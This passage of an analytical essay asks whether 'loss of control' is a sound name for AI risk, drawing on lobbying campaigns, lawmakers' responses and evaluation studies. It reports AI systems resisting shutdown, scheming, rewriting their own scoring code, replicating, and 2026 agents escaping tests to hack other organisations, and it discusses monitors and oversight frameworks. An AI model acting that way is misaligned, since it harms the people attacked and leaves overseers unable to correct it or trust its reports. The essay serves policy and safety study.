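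Defenders of the phrase could reply that the few wouldn't keep their power for long. Kulveit and colleagues cite an argument by Millidge that owning capital isn't enough to stay powerful when technology changes quickly. England's landed aristocrats were in a strong position when the industrial revolution began, but they lost power to entrepreneurs. A small ruling group would also depend on AI systems to monitor its other AI systems. Kulveit and colleagues think AI might work too fast, and on too large a scale, for people to oversee it closely.

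However, the aristocrats lost to other people, who had plans of their own. Obedient machines might keep a ruling family in place for centuries. Nothing in these sources rules that out, so the reply doesn't cover every gradual failure. In this case the phrase could even do harm, because saying that humanity has "lost control" when three companies have gained it would shift responsibility away from those companies. Ahmed feared that talk of machines going rogue would have the same effect.

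### One name for two routes

Even if slow and sudden failures both end with people unable to recover control, it doesn't follow that one name describes both well. Kasirzadeh accepts that both of her routes can lead to system-wide catastrophe, but says that they do so "through fundamentally different causal mechanisms". A company can go bankrupt overnight through fraud or over thirty years of small losses, and "bankruptcy" is a good word for both because it doesn't suggest either. Critics complain that "loss of control" does suggest one, and showing that both kinds of failure end the same way doesn't answer that complaint.

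There is some evidence that a name or story can mislead in the opposite direction. Shulman complained that Christiano's writing led readers to think that no robot army ever takes over. He cited a Vox article that described Christiano's first scenario as human irrelevance and took "influence" in the second to mean persuading people. Christiano agreed that the word was probably misleading, since he had meant it to include controlling the military. But he didn't want to put the robots first, because he thought readers who picture killer robots tend to assume that the problem is to stop AI from killing people, which he considered much easier than the real problem. Shulman answered that readers need to understand both how the world gets onto the bad path and where the path leads.

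This disagreement concerned one post and one article, so it can't show what most readers would think. But it gives defenders a better argument than the shared end state alone. Readers can overlook the violence at the end of a gradual failure if the phrase suggests only drift, and they can overlook the drift if it suggests only an escape.

An obvious compromise is to add an adjective. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) has a category called "gradual loss of control", which it defines much as Kasirzadeh does, as small disruptions that weaken society until a critical event triggers a catastrophe. But in the pathway it then describes, AI takes people's jobs until they can't afford to survive, and no critical event is needed. So even the longer name covers two processes, only one of which ends in a sudden collapse.

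Kulveit and colleagues write at one point of "a gradual loss of control of our own civilization", but they chose "disempowerment" for their title, and Chin and colleagues observe that the paper doesn't explicitly frame its scenario as AI loss of control. The words "of our own civilization" may do more than "gradual" to prevent a misunderstanding, because "loss of control" can also be read as losing control of a model, which is the subject of the EU's Code of Practice. A company that reads the Code will ask whether it can still control its model, and both insurers could truthfully answer yes.

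## What has moved lawmakers so far

The argument for concrete scenarios includes a prediction that lawmakers will act if they can picture people losing control of AI. By December 2026 there were at least three cases to check this against. An advocacy group had briefed more than a hundred British parliamentarians, the vice president of the United States had read a detailed story about AI taking over, and AI agents had got out of their tests and into other organisations' computers. Politicians signed statements, held hearings and drafted bills, but it is hard to tell whether they did so because they had a vivid picture of lost control.

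### ControlAI's briefings

ControlAI, an advocacy group that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, asks British parliamentarians to back a short statement calling for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems. The statement cites calls from Nobel prize winners, AI scientists and company chiefs for action on the risk of extinction from AI.

García Martínez (2025), the group's policy adviser, reported in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that she had briefed over 70 parliamentarians by mid-May 2025 and that one in three of the lawmakers she met had backed the statement. Her update, *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, covers September 2024 to February 2026, when she gave 140 introductory briefings, 126 to parliamentarians and 14 to their staff alone. About 42% of the sample were MPs and 35% were members of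 the House of Lords, with the rest from the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. By February 2026, over 100 parliamentarians had backed the statement.

When ControlAI first showed the statement to some staffers and MPs, they all predicted that nobody would sign anything with the word "extinction" in it, but people did sign. This gives some support to defenders who want a name that brings the worst outcomes to mind. However, the statement doesn't use the phrase "loss of control" or explain how extinction would happen, so signing it didn't mean endorsing a particular scenario.

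García Martínez also advises against starting a meeting with a scenario. If she opened by claiming that AI could cause extinction, the parliamentarian would ask how, and she thinks an adviser from a campaign group lacks the authority to answer convincingly. Describing an AI that escapes containment at that point "can seem abrupt" unless she has prepared the parliamentarian for it. Instead, she hands over the 2023 statement in which experts called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, and lets the parliamentarian look for familiar names among the signatories.

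By then the listener usually wants to know why the people who build AI are worried. She explains how developers train AI systems and gives examples of what models have done, such as scheming in Apollo Research's experiments. She often adds a newspaper article about a model that tried to stop itself from being shut down. Then she makes a clear request. She learned to make the request sooner in these conversations after one parliamentarian interrupted her to complain that they could go home "very aware and still not know what to do".

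This partly fits the reply about concrete scenarios, since an experiment is concrete and a request gives the lawmaker something to do. García Martínez jokes that one robot doing a backflip gives people more of a gut feeling for what is coming than any polished pitch. But her examples are what models have already done, and she relies on other people's authority before she asks anyone to imagine the future.

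When García Martínez raises loss of control by name, she cites the *International AI Safety Report*, the Singapore Consensus and a 2025 Munich speech by Peter Kyle, then the British technology secretary. Kyle also cited the report. The report covers both passive and active loss of control, but the passage she quotes from Kyle's speech is mostly about the active kind, describing agents that act "of their own accord" and risks that come from the models themselves.

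### Why the numbers can't settle it

All of these figures come from the campaign itself and have no comparison group. Parliamentarians who accept a meeting about AI may already be more worried than those who ignore the email. More importantly for the argument about names, ControlAI never tested a rival message, such as a story like the welfare ministry's, on a similar group of MPs while keeping the famous signatories and the request the same.

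Something other than briefings also seems to explain much of the later growth. The campaign had about 25 supporters in May 2025 (one in three of just over 70 lawmakers), so it gained roughly another 75 by February 2026. García Martínez gave fewer than 60 new briefings to parliamentarians in those nine months. Even if everyone at those briefings had signed, some of the new supporters must have been people she had briefed earlier or had never briefed.

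According to García Martínez, the first ten supporters were the hardest to get, and the next thirty or forty came steadily as she gave more briefings. After that, supporters began introducing their colleagues, and MPs found it easier to sign once people they trusted had done so. More constituents were also writing to MPs. She also attributes the growth in support to sexualised deepfakes, which had made the harms of AI harder to ignore, and to people seeing the technology improve in their daily lives. A lawmaker could have signed for any of these reasons without picturing a machine escaping.

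lgonza and a co-author compared the campaign with eight others in an assessment on the Effective Altruism Forum. The assessment isn't independent, because the authors belong to a group that works with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff helped to found. ControlAI also commented on the draft. The authors disclose all of this and invite criticism.

They counted 125 supporters by 5 May 2026, and found that about 48.5% of the politicians they met who weren't already supporters signed afterwards, up from one in three a year earlier. García Martínez says she keeps her pitch mostly the same. The rise could be due to the growing list of colleagues who had signed, better delivery, or the news.

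The authors conclude that ControlAI recruited parliamentarians at or near the fastest rate of the campaigns they looked at. They count sixteen months from December 2024, which gives 7.8 supporters a month. García Martínez dates the first briefings to September 2024, which lowers the rate to about 6.3. The People's Pledge, which campaigned for a referendum on the EU, signed up 87 MPs in about a year, or 7.3 a month, while only about 46 of ControlAI's supporters sit in the House of Commons. The conclusion is still plausible, because the People's Pledge started with a sympathetic press and a public that already wanted a referendum, and ControlAI had neither. But it is a conclusion about speed of recruitment, and comparing ControlAI with campaigns on issues such as climate and Palestine can't show which way of describing AI risk works best.

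lgonza and the co-author say the signatures led to two debates in the House of Lords and an amendment, proposed by a cross-party group of MPs in March 2026, that would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. The House of Commons had not considered the amendment when the two wrote. Most of the supporters were backbenchers or peers, who don't set government policy. Ministers do, and between late 2024 and the end of 2025 they had at least 530 recorded meetings about AI with the industry and its allies, and roughly one with ControlAI.

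### What the vice president took from *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* is a much better test of vividness, because it is a scenario from beginning to end and JD Vance has read it. Daniel Kokotajlo discussed it on Ross Douthat's podcast Interesting Times in May 2025. When Vance later appeared on the podcast, he told Douthat that he had read the earlier guest's paper. Axios' *First look* (2026) also names Vance as a reader.

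Douthat asked Vance whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, though not like Skynet. Vance said he didn't know. He worried that China might keep going while America paused, and that Americans would then be "enslaved" to AI that China controlled.

Critics of *AI 2027* took this answer as a sign that the story had failed. They thought Vance had read its plot about an AI race as a warning about China, and that policymakers choosing between a pause and staying ahead of China will always reject the pause. Others found this unfair. Washington had treated technology as a contest with China for years, so they were impressed that a vice president would consider a pause at all, and they thought he had understood the danger of losing control.

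The second group is right that the race came first. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, bought a full-page ad in *The Washington Post* the day after Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025 to tell the new president that "America Must Win the AI War". *AI 2027* appeared more than two months later. Vance could therefore have given the same answer about China without reading it, but he might also have given the same answer about a pause. We can't tell what the story changed without knowing what he thought before he read it.

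His later remarks don't suggest that the takeover story had a lasting effect on him. In September 2026 he told AI companies to stop if they were building Frankenstein's monster, and to give other businesses the tools to defend themselves. Antena 3's *„Dacă tot creați monstrul lui Frankenstein, opriți-vă”*, which relays a report from The Guardian, adds that he suspected the companies of using their safety warnings as a Trojan horse. In an interview that week he said he saw no evidence that AI would destroy human life as it does in the Terminator films. Arvinte (2026), in *Vance pune capăt nebuniei cu „AI care va distruge omenirea”*, reports that he was far more worried about a slow and steady intrusion into people's privacy. He also feared that AI would worsen economic inequality.

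At the end of the month Vance returned to the films. IANS's *AI won't become Skynet, says Vance* quotes him as saying that many Americans hear "AI" and think of Skynet, and "that's just not gonna happen". He thought the most obvious danger so far was that the models help hackers. CNews' *Вице-президент США* (2026) reports that in a December speech in Alabama he said AI could bring great prosperity but could also leave Americans in something like wage slavery in their own country. He also said that people should control the robots, not the reverse.

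Critics of "loss of control" could cite Vance's response as evidence. He had read one of the most detailed takeover scenarios available, yet he dismissed takeover by comparing it to a film, while taking several slower harms seriously. If the phrase had made him think of ministries and markets, the comparison to Skynet would not have worked as a rebuttal. But Vance also had political reasons to resist the companies' warnings. He opposed what he called a massive new regulatory regime and preferred to rely on competition and existing product liability law, so he might have found a reason to dismiss a story about a welfare ministry too. The slower harms, such as loss of privacy and inequality, are also different from losing control. Americans could have very little privacy and still be able to change their government's policy.

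The AI Futures Project has followed its story, *AI 2027*, with a proposal. Axios reports that the group's next essay calls for delaying superintelligence until 2040, partly by slowing research and partly by spreading power across more companies and countries. The proposal answers the question about China more directly than *AI 2027* did, but it's too early to say whether it has persuaded anyone in government.

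### The incidents of 2026 and what followed

In 2026 lawmakers had real events to respond to: the Anthropic incident and, above all, the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face in July.

Within the month, on 23 July, members of the House of Representatives proposed a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). On 29 September a campaign group sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident, and the next day a Senate subcommittee held a hearing titled "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks". Witnesses described how the agents had carried out the hack, and senators disagreed about whether slowing AI would hand China the lead (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to appear.

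Josh Hawley, who chaired the hearing, wanted developers to pay for the damage their systems cause. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) describes a bill that he and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, introduced to make the developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) notes that Hawley's call for new rules put him at odds with the White House and much of his party.

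The White House preferred a voluntary accord, which Trump signed in September with the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The accord relies largely on internal and outside auditors to assess safety, and Trump has encouraged the industry to police itself, according to the Associated Press article *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, published by the local news site WPXI.

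In November, a cross-party group in the House formed an AI safety caucus with more than two dozen members. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that they plan to work out the causes when an AI system malfunctions or is compromised, and to advise Congress on its response. That month, a Democratic senator and a Republican senator also wrote to the chair of the White House's AI task force to demand better defences and strong security standards for autonomous agents. *US senators warn White House that AI-enabled cyber threats are outpacing defences* (2026) reports that the examples in their letter included rogue AI disrupting banking services.

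By December, Congress had many bills and drafts but no agreement on which ideas should become law. The leading proposals included federal safety standards, mandatory incident reports and a "kill switch" that would let certain companies stop their own systems. Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence.

### Would it have happened anyway?

The incidents very likely caused some of what lawmakers have done, though the order of events alone doesn't show that they caused all of it. It's hard to imagine a Senate hearing on attacks by AI agents in September 2026 if no agent had attacked anyone, and the senators who wrote to the White House gave recent incidents as their reason.

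But several of the ideas are older than the hack. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill dates from 2025, and British MPs proposed emergency powers to shut down AI systems four months before agents broke into Hugging Face. The incidents probably changed how soon politicians acted and what they wrote the bills about. Hawley's 2025 bill is about evaluating scenarios, while his 2026 bill is about who pays after a hack.

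The voluntary accord is the weakest evidence that a picture of AI takeover persuaded anyone. Trump wrote in the same month he signed it that the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity was a hoax, Antena 3 reported. He may have signed to reassure voters, to head off legislation, or because the companies offered him something that had little downside.

Warnings from insiders also influenced lawmakers. The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September with a warning about extinction, and within days both Trump and Vance were publicly dismissing such fears. Coxon attracted a great deal of attention without giving a concrete scenario in which AI kills everyone. He admitted that such scenarios are very hard to get across and said he had to work on it. In November, Meta's chief AI officer warned that people could lose control of AI that improves itself, and Representative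 Yassamin Ansari asked how many more engineers and scientists would have to warn Congress before it regulated the industry. Sanders cited Geoffrey Hinton. Ansari and Sanders were both relying on who had given the warning, as García Martínez does when she opens her meetings.

The executive at Meta was Alexandr Wang, who had told Trump to win the "AI War" less than two years earlier. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* quotes him as writing that people shouldn't be okay with a "handover" of society to AI. This is close to passive loss of control, which shows that industry warnings can include that risk. Ansari responded by calling for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, but neither is designed to stop a society from handing over its decisions to ordinary systems.

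The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. More than half of voters told an NBC exit poll that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice, though the poll put the two together, so some may have been thinking about their electricity bills. In a September poll, 64% of Americans said that AI was developing too fast. Lawmakers have also demanded tighter controls on chip exports. Nat Purser, who works on American policy at an institute that promotes audits of AI, told the Associated Press, without mentioning the hack, that she had become more hopeful about federal rules because the public was more engaged and states were passing their own laws.

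In a different kind of demonstration, government investigators asked four popular chatbots to plan a terrorist attack in the United States, and all four produced a plan in under 12 hours. CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* reported that Senator Maggie Hassan, who will chair the Homeland Security Committee, promised hearings in January. No system in those tests escaped anyone's control. If lawmakers respond to concrete evidence in general, defenders are right that a definition alone isn't enough, but they can't conclude that the evidence has to show AI escaping human control.

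The events of 2026 are good evidence that lawmakers react to incidents, but much weaker evidence that they act on scenarios that haven't happened. Lawmakers who ignore a scenario when it is described to them may still act once it occurs.

Critics of the phrase object to what lawmakers did next. Most of these measures are about agents that hack or systems that someone needs to switch off, which is roughly what critics predicted would happen if legislators pictured a runaway agent. However, any government would probably pass laws about hacking after a hack, whatever it called the danger.

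### Experiments on messages

Experiments avoid the problem of inferring cause from sequence, because researchers assign messages to participants at random. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online survey experiments with a total of 10,800 participants. Some participants saw headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, others saw headlines about its present effects on society, and others read about its benefits. Hoes and Gilardi registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to search for a convenient result afterwards.

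Researchers tested whether talk of catastrophe takes attention away from harms that are already happening, such as biased systems. It didn't, and participants were much more worried about the immediate risks than about the existential ones. This helps the case for keeping a dramatic name, because a common complaint about dramatic warnings is that they crowd out other concerns.

The experiments don't settle the dispute about "loss of control", though. A biased hiring system is an immediate harm but usually not a case of people losing control of their institutions, so we can't infer much about the second from worry about the first. The experiments also used headlines, which are much shorter than scenarios. And survey participants can worry about two things at once without giving anything up, whereas a committee that spends its autumn on rogue agents has less time for the welfare system.

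*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) used a simpler design, surveying the audience of a book talk at Harvard in March 2026 before and after the event. The survey asked how large people thought the risk was, how confident they were and how much priority it deserved. It can pick up a change over one evening, but people who go to a talk on AI risk aren't typical of the public or of parliament. The survey also couldn't compare different messages, because everyone attended the same event.

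### A test with two stories and two names

To settle the matter, an experiment would have to separate the effect of the name from the effect of the story. Researchers could give each lawmaker an account of the runaway agent, an equally long and detailed account of the welfare ministry, or a bare definition with no story. In each group, half would see the risk called "loss of control" and half would see a blander name, such as "failures of AI oversight". The expert signatories and the request would be the same for everyone, since García Martínez's experience suggests that these matter a good deal.

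The researchers would then need to measure whether each lawmaker does anything, such as signing a statement or asking for a meeting, and how the lawmaker pictures the danger a month later. For the second measure, they could ask the lawmaker to give an example of the danger in their own words, and to choose between funding a test of shutdown mechanisms and funding an audit of whether officials can still do their jobs without AI. If those who had read only a definition of "loss of control" described an escape much more often than those who had read the blander name, critics would have the evidence they currently lack. If the name made no difference once people had read a story, both sides could work on better stories instead of arguing about the name.

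The main obstacle is the number of lawmakers. For a comparison of two messages, the usual formula for the size of each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares who sign after each message. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. If one message persuades 33% and the other 43%, n is about 366 per message, so the experiment needs about 730 lawmakers. ControlAI held about 160 meetings in sixteen months and at that rate would need around six years to meet that many. If it had split its first 140 briefings evenly between two messages, it could have reliably detected only gaps of about 23 percentage points or more, such as 33% against 56%.

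Lawmakers also talk to each other. ControlAI's supporters recruited their colleagues, so an MP who had heard one story would soon pass it on to an MP who was supposed to hear the other. Researchers could avoid this by giving everyone in the same legislature the same message, but they would then need many legislatures and even more people. The fifty American state legislatures might be suitable, and sending a short written message would take much less work than holding a meeting.

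A smaller version would take almost no extra effort. García Martínez keeps about 80% of her pitch the same and uses the rest to try new angles and examples. She now chooses these by judgement, and she suggests testing new ones on staffers first because they give franker feedback. If she tossed a coin before each meeting to choose between the runaway agent and the ministry, and recorded which one she used, she would have the beginnings of a comparison group.

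## Whether research and testing keep the broad meaning

Experiments on lawmakers could show what people picture when they hear "loss of control". What researchers, companies and regulators measure under that name already provides another kind of evidence. Broadening a definition to cover both the runaway agent and the welfare ministry costs nothing, but testing costs money, and someone has to decide what to count. So far, most of those who have had to decide have counted things that an AI model does.

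### Nineteen studies and eight properties

In October 2026, Uuk and colleagues published what is probably the most thorough review of the experimental evidence. They took eight properties from published accounts of how AI could escape human control and collected 19 studies that tested AI systems for these properties. They judged each study on three kinds of validity.

Construct validity is whether a test measures the property it is meant to measure. For example, a model that recognises a test may understand its own situation, or it may have seen the questions in its training data. Content validity is whether the test covers the whole property. Both studies of self-preservation tested how models respond to a sudden threat, but neither tested whether models slowly gather resources to make themselves harder to remove. External validity is whether the result would hold outside the laboratory.

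Three of the authors scored every study as reasonable, questionable or insufficient on each kind of validity, and the majority decided. A single "insufficient" made a study's evidence "speculative". Otherwise, the evidence was strong if the study had two or more scores of "reasonable", and weak if it had fewer. A property with only weak evidence is called "weakly plausible" or "weakly implausible", depending on whether the evidence is for or against it.

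The table gives the verdict on each property and the range of verdicts that stricter or more lenient scorers would have given. The study counts add up to 25 because some studies tested several properties.

| Property | Meaning | Studies | Verdict | Strictest to most lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | Plans and acts on its own | 3 | Weakly plausible | Speculative to highly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | Copies itself and maintains the copies | 2 | Speculative | Speculative to weakly plausible |
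| Goal misgeneralisation | Learns the wrong goal in training | 1 | Weakly plausible | Speculative to weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | Changes people's minds | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative to weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking | Exploits flaws in how training scores it | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative to weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | Resists being shut down | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative to weakly plausible |
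| Situational awareness | Knows what it is and what situation it is in | 6 | Weakly implausible | Highly implausible to weakly plausible |
| Strategic deception | Creates false beliefs to get something else | 7 | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible to highly plausible |

Uuk and colleagues also call loss of control as a whole "weakly plausible", which is a grade for the evidence, not a probability. A 1% risk and a 50% risk could get the same grade if the studies behind them were equally good. They did not combine the eight verdicts into an estimate, because nobody knows how the properties would work together.

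The grades are low mainly because the experiments are artificial. In one of the two studies of reward hacking, Denison and colleagues trained models on a series of tasks that offered more and more opportunity to cheat. Some models then rewrote the code that scored them without being trained to, and further training didn't remove the behaviour. But it happened less than 1% of the time, and ordinary training may never create the same conditions. In the two studies of replication, Pan and colleagues reported that AI systems could copy themselves, but Black and colleagues tested the separate skills involved and found that models fell short. Neither study showed a model copying itself repeatedly without help while finding its own resources and avoiding detection.

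No study scored "reasonable" on external validity. For the most dangerous properties, perhaps none ever will, because a responsible researcher can't, for example, release a model onto the internet to see whether it spreads. Uuk and colleagues therefore warn against treating weak evidence as a sign that the danger is small. The review covers only systems available up to mid-2025, so it includes none of the agents behind the incidents of 2026.

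The authors chose studies partly for their influence, which probably favoured striking results, yet even these studies got only weak grades. However, the scoring is fairly coarse. All three scorers agreed on 60% of the 75 scores, and 79% of their individual ratings were the middle one. When most studies get the same mark, the scores can show that the field has a general problem with realism, but they don't help much in deciding which studies to trust.

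### The choice of power-seeking AI

Uuk and colleagues excluded the broad meaning from their review before anyone scored a study. They start from four kinds of control that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy distinguished. A system can follow orders literally, apply common sense to them, work out what the person intends, or act without orders on what it believes people would approve of. The review covers failures of common sense and of understanding people's intentions. It leaves out literal obedience and full delegation, the first and last kinds, because they think these raise separate safety problems. Yet they report that Yampolskiy thinks delegating decisions entirely to AI would itself lead to loss of control.

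They also use the *International AI Safety Report*'s distinction between active and passive loss, and focus on active loss that nobody intended. Within that category, they study only power-seeking AI, which gathers resources and resists correction. They chose this scenario because they consider its consequences the most severe and irreversible, since it is harder to recover from such a system than from one that is merely unpredictable.

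That is plausible, but it compares two kinds of misbehaving system. It doesn't show that people could recover more easily from passive loss, in which the systems may not misbehave at all. Kulveit and colleagues argue that a slow loss could be permanent too. Uuk and colleagues' reason would justify leaving out an erratic chatbot, but they need another to leave out the ministry.

Convenience probably influenced the choice as well. The authors focused on what systems can do rather than what they tend to do, partly because there was more research on capabilities. They also excluded studies that didn't discuss their connection to loss of control. Even if the authors had wanted to include passive loss, this rule would have excluded a study of officials who had stopped checking benefit decisions unless it discussed that connection.

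This matters for policy because Uuk and colleagues want regulators to decide how much attention to give a risk partly by the quality of the evidence for it. They sensibly warn that a risk with complicated causes will look less proven than an equally dangerous one with simple causes, and that regulators should allow for this. Passive loss has even more complicated causes, so the warning should apply to it more strongly. But a regulator using the review would find no grade for passive loss, not even "speculative".

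### How 130 works became 12 scenarios

Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research kept the broad meaning for longer. Most of the 130 works they reviewed never used the phrase "loss of control", so they included any scenario that met one of four official definitions. One of these, from the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, set a very low threshold.

At the next step, they narrowed the 40 scenarios that passed to the 12 whose economic damage they could estimate. They found published estimates for a similar event for six of these and made their own rough calculations for the other six. They dropped some scenarios because the uncertainty was too large for a single figure to mean much.

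Four of the 12 scenarios end in human extinction. The other eight are two engineered pandemics, two failures of critical infrastructure, and one each of war, cyberattack, economic disruption and mass manipulation. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that extinction may be slightly over-represented because its cost is easy to calculate. The most expensive scenario costs $550 trillion.

This method is also why the study leaves out human disempowerment, which Stix and colleagues consider too uncertain. The main difficulty may instead be that if people grow richer while they lose their say, as in relative disempowerment, an estimate of economic damage could come out at zero or even as a gain. Stix and colleagues suggest that later researchers could try other measures, such as people's health or wellbeing. Those might not capture the loss either, since someone with no influence over her government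 can be healthy and fairly content.

The filter also weakens the team's conclusion that writers don't use "loss of control" for small failures. Keeping only scenarios with a calculable cost will tend to select large, sudden disasters, because economists have already priced those. The 28 excluded scenarios might have led to a different conclusion.

### What AI companies test for

The April 2026 version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* puts misalignment in the same category as AI that can do AI research. The other categories are weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. For each category, Google works out how a model could cause severe harm and sets a threshold at the minimum capabilities the model would need to do so. If a model reaches none of the thresholds, Google considers the risk acceptable. Google has other procedures for other risks, but the ministry's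 systems would pass this one immediately because they only need to be able to sort benefit claims.

Google's misalignment category has become more specific. In the September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, the section on misalignment was exploratory and concerned reasoning that could let a model "undermine human control". The April 2026 version has a level called "Stealth and Situational Awareness", with a procedure for deciding whether a model that reaches it is safe enough to release. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter's analysis of the change, considers the update an improvement overall but notes that the company still relies on its own judgment with little outside accountability. Stealth is easier to test for than undermining human control, but it is also closer to the image of a hidden, scheming machine that critics complain about.

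One part of Google's framework is wider. It sets thresholds for AI research ability because such ability might "reduce society's overall ability to manage AI risks", whether through misalignment, misuse or structural causes. Google may consider how much AI is speeding up the company's own research when judging whether a model has reached these thresholds. So a company can measure AI's effects on at least its own organisation, as well as a model's behaviour in tests.

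Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* lists "loss of control" as one of three areas of catastrophic risk, alongside cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks, and Meta describes the section on it as new. According to Chin and colleagues, the section focuses on ways Meta could lose the ability to understand and oversee its systems. That could cover careless overseers, but the examples they list are abilities of the model: doing AI research autonomously, noticing when it is being tested or monitored, and changing its behaviour when monitored.

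Chin and colleagues also summarise xAI's 2025 policy, which divides AI risk into malicious use and loss of control. For loss of control, xAI measures tendencies such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Sycophancy is the item on any company's list most relevant to this dispute, because people who are always told they are right may well stop checking. But xAI measures the flattery itself, and measuring passive loss of control would require observing what users do after they are flattered.

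Companies unsurprisingly test their own models rather than inspect how customers use them. Google can't send inspectors into a customer's benefits office, and most people would object if it tried. A public regulator can't give the same reason for testing only the models.

### What the European Commission is paying for

In 2025 the European Commission invited bids for technical help with enforcing the AI Act. Its tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, divides the work into six lots. Five cover particular risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation and "sociotechnical" risks. The sixth covers shared software for testing AI agents. The tender was worth €9.08 million in total, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*.

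Contractors for each of the five risks have broadly the same tasks. They hold workshops with officials to agree on a risk model, scenarios and thresholds. They also build private tests for the Commission, adapt public ones, write a standard procedure for assessing the risk, and regularly brief officials on new models and incidents. This should satisfy defenders of concrete scenarios, since the scenarios have to lead to thresholds and tests.

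Late that year METR won its contract to help officials spot AI models that evade human oversight, The Irish Times reported. According to the Commission's procurement records, loss of control "may result in large-scale safety or security threats". Epoch AI, a non-profit that tracks AI developments, will support the work on loss of control. EquiStamp, an American company that looks for weaknesses in AI systems, also has a contract.

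METR's other work suggests what it means by the term. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes plans to assess the risk of loss of control across the industry by measuring how well models act autonomously, how far they can automate AI research, and how well automated monitors catch bad behaviour. In May 2026 METR's lawyers, Neal & Leroy (2026), announced that it had assessed these risks for models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. The work on monitors touches on passive loss, because a company that leaves the checking to an AI monitor has handed over some of its oversight. But METR measures whether the monitor works, and a monitor could work well for years while staff forgot how to do the checking themselves.

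Critics could say that the ministry's troubles would fit better under sociotechnical risks than under loss of control. The tender notice doesn't define "sociotechnical", but the Commission gave the work on those risks to a different contractor, Technopolis Group, a consultancy that had helped to prepare the Code of Practice. Technopolis says it will develop ways to model and test for these risks. The AI Act also treats the use of AI to decide who gets welfare benefits as "high risk", and The Irish Times notes that such uses will require extra human oversight. European law therefore mostly deals with the ministry's troubles under other names, and an official responsible for "loss of control" could reasonably think that a colleague was responsible for benefit offices.

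### Breadth against concreteness

The first two replies are hard to combine because the first depends on a broad definition and the second depends on people being able to test for something. The Code of Practice refers to losing the ability to direct, modify or shut down a model. A tester can order a model to shut down and see whether it does, but no single order would show her whether a country can still direct its welfare system. A tester who has to write down a procedure will probably pick one model and a task that takes an afternoon. Deception, self-copying and resistance to shutdown can all be tested this way, and they are what critics expected testers to look for.

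This tendency has exceptions. *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an opinion piece about military AI in Eurasia Review, proposes a concrete test that doesn't require a rogue machine. It argues that control has failed when the people responsible can no longer prevent, interrupt or contain an AI system's unauthorised actions in the time available. In its example, an officer suspends a logistics system after discovering bad data. The screen confirms the order, but a second program keeps redirecting shipments through another service. Nobody has to prove that the program meant to disobey. The test is how long it takes to withdraw the system's authority everywhere, including from any programs it has given tasks to.

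The ministry would pass the main part of this test, because its systems never do anything unauthorised. But the author also wants operators to practise working without the AI, so that they never become too dependent on it to switch it off. The ministry would fail that exercise immediately. The exercise is as concrete as testing whether a model lies, but it tests the staff. A broad term can therefore still lead to definite tests, if somebody is willing to test people and institutions as well as models.

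### Measuring the measurable first

Defenders can answer that it makes sense to define a danger broadly and start by measuring the parts that people know how to measure. This argument does not appear in quite this form in any of these sources. But Uuk and colleagues list their study's exclusion of passive loss as a limitation, and published their scoring rules so that others could add studies.

Other fields have also started with narrow measures. Labour statisticians usually count people as unemployed only if they have recently looked for work, which leaves out those who have given up. That doesn't mean the statisticians think giving up is harmless, and the United States also publishes wider rates that include some of these people. The narrow figure was a reasonable starting point, but it would be inadequate on its own, especially if ministers came to believe that it covered everyone without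 a job.

The answer assumes that active loss is easier to measure, which is only partly true. Experiments on a model are easier to set up, but their results may not apply outside the laboratory. An auditor studying passive loss can watch officials at work in a real ministry, so external validity is much less of a problem, but construct validity is difficult. If officials overturn one decision in a thousand, the system may be very accurate, or nobody may be reading the files. She could find out by planting mistakes in some of the files and counting how many the officials catch, much as airports insert pictures of weapons into X-ray scans to test the staff. This test would measure only whether officials notice errors, not whether a new government could change the policy.

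Measurement has started with models partly because it is done by AI companies and specialists in testing AI, who have access to models but not to government ministries. The principle of measuring first what can be measured doesn't by itself require starting with models.

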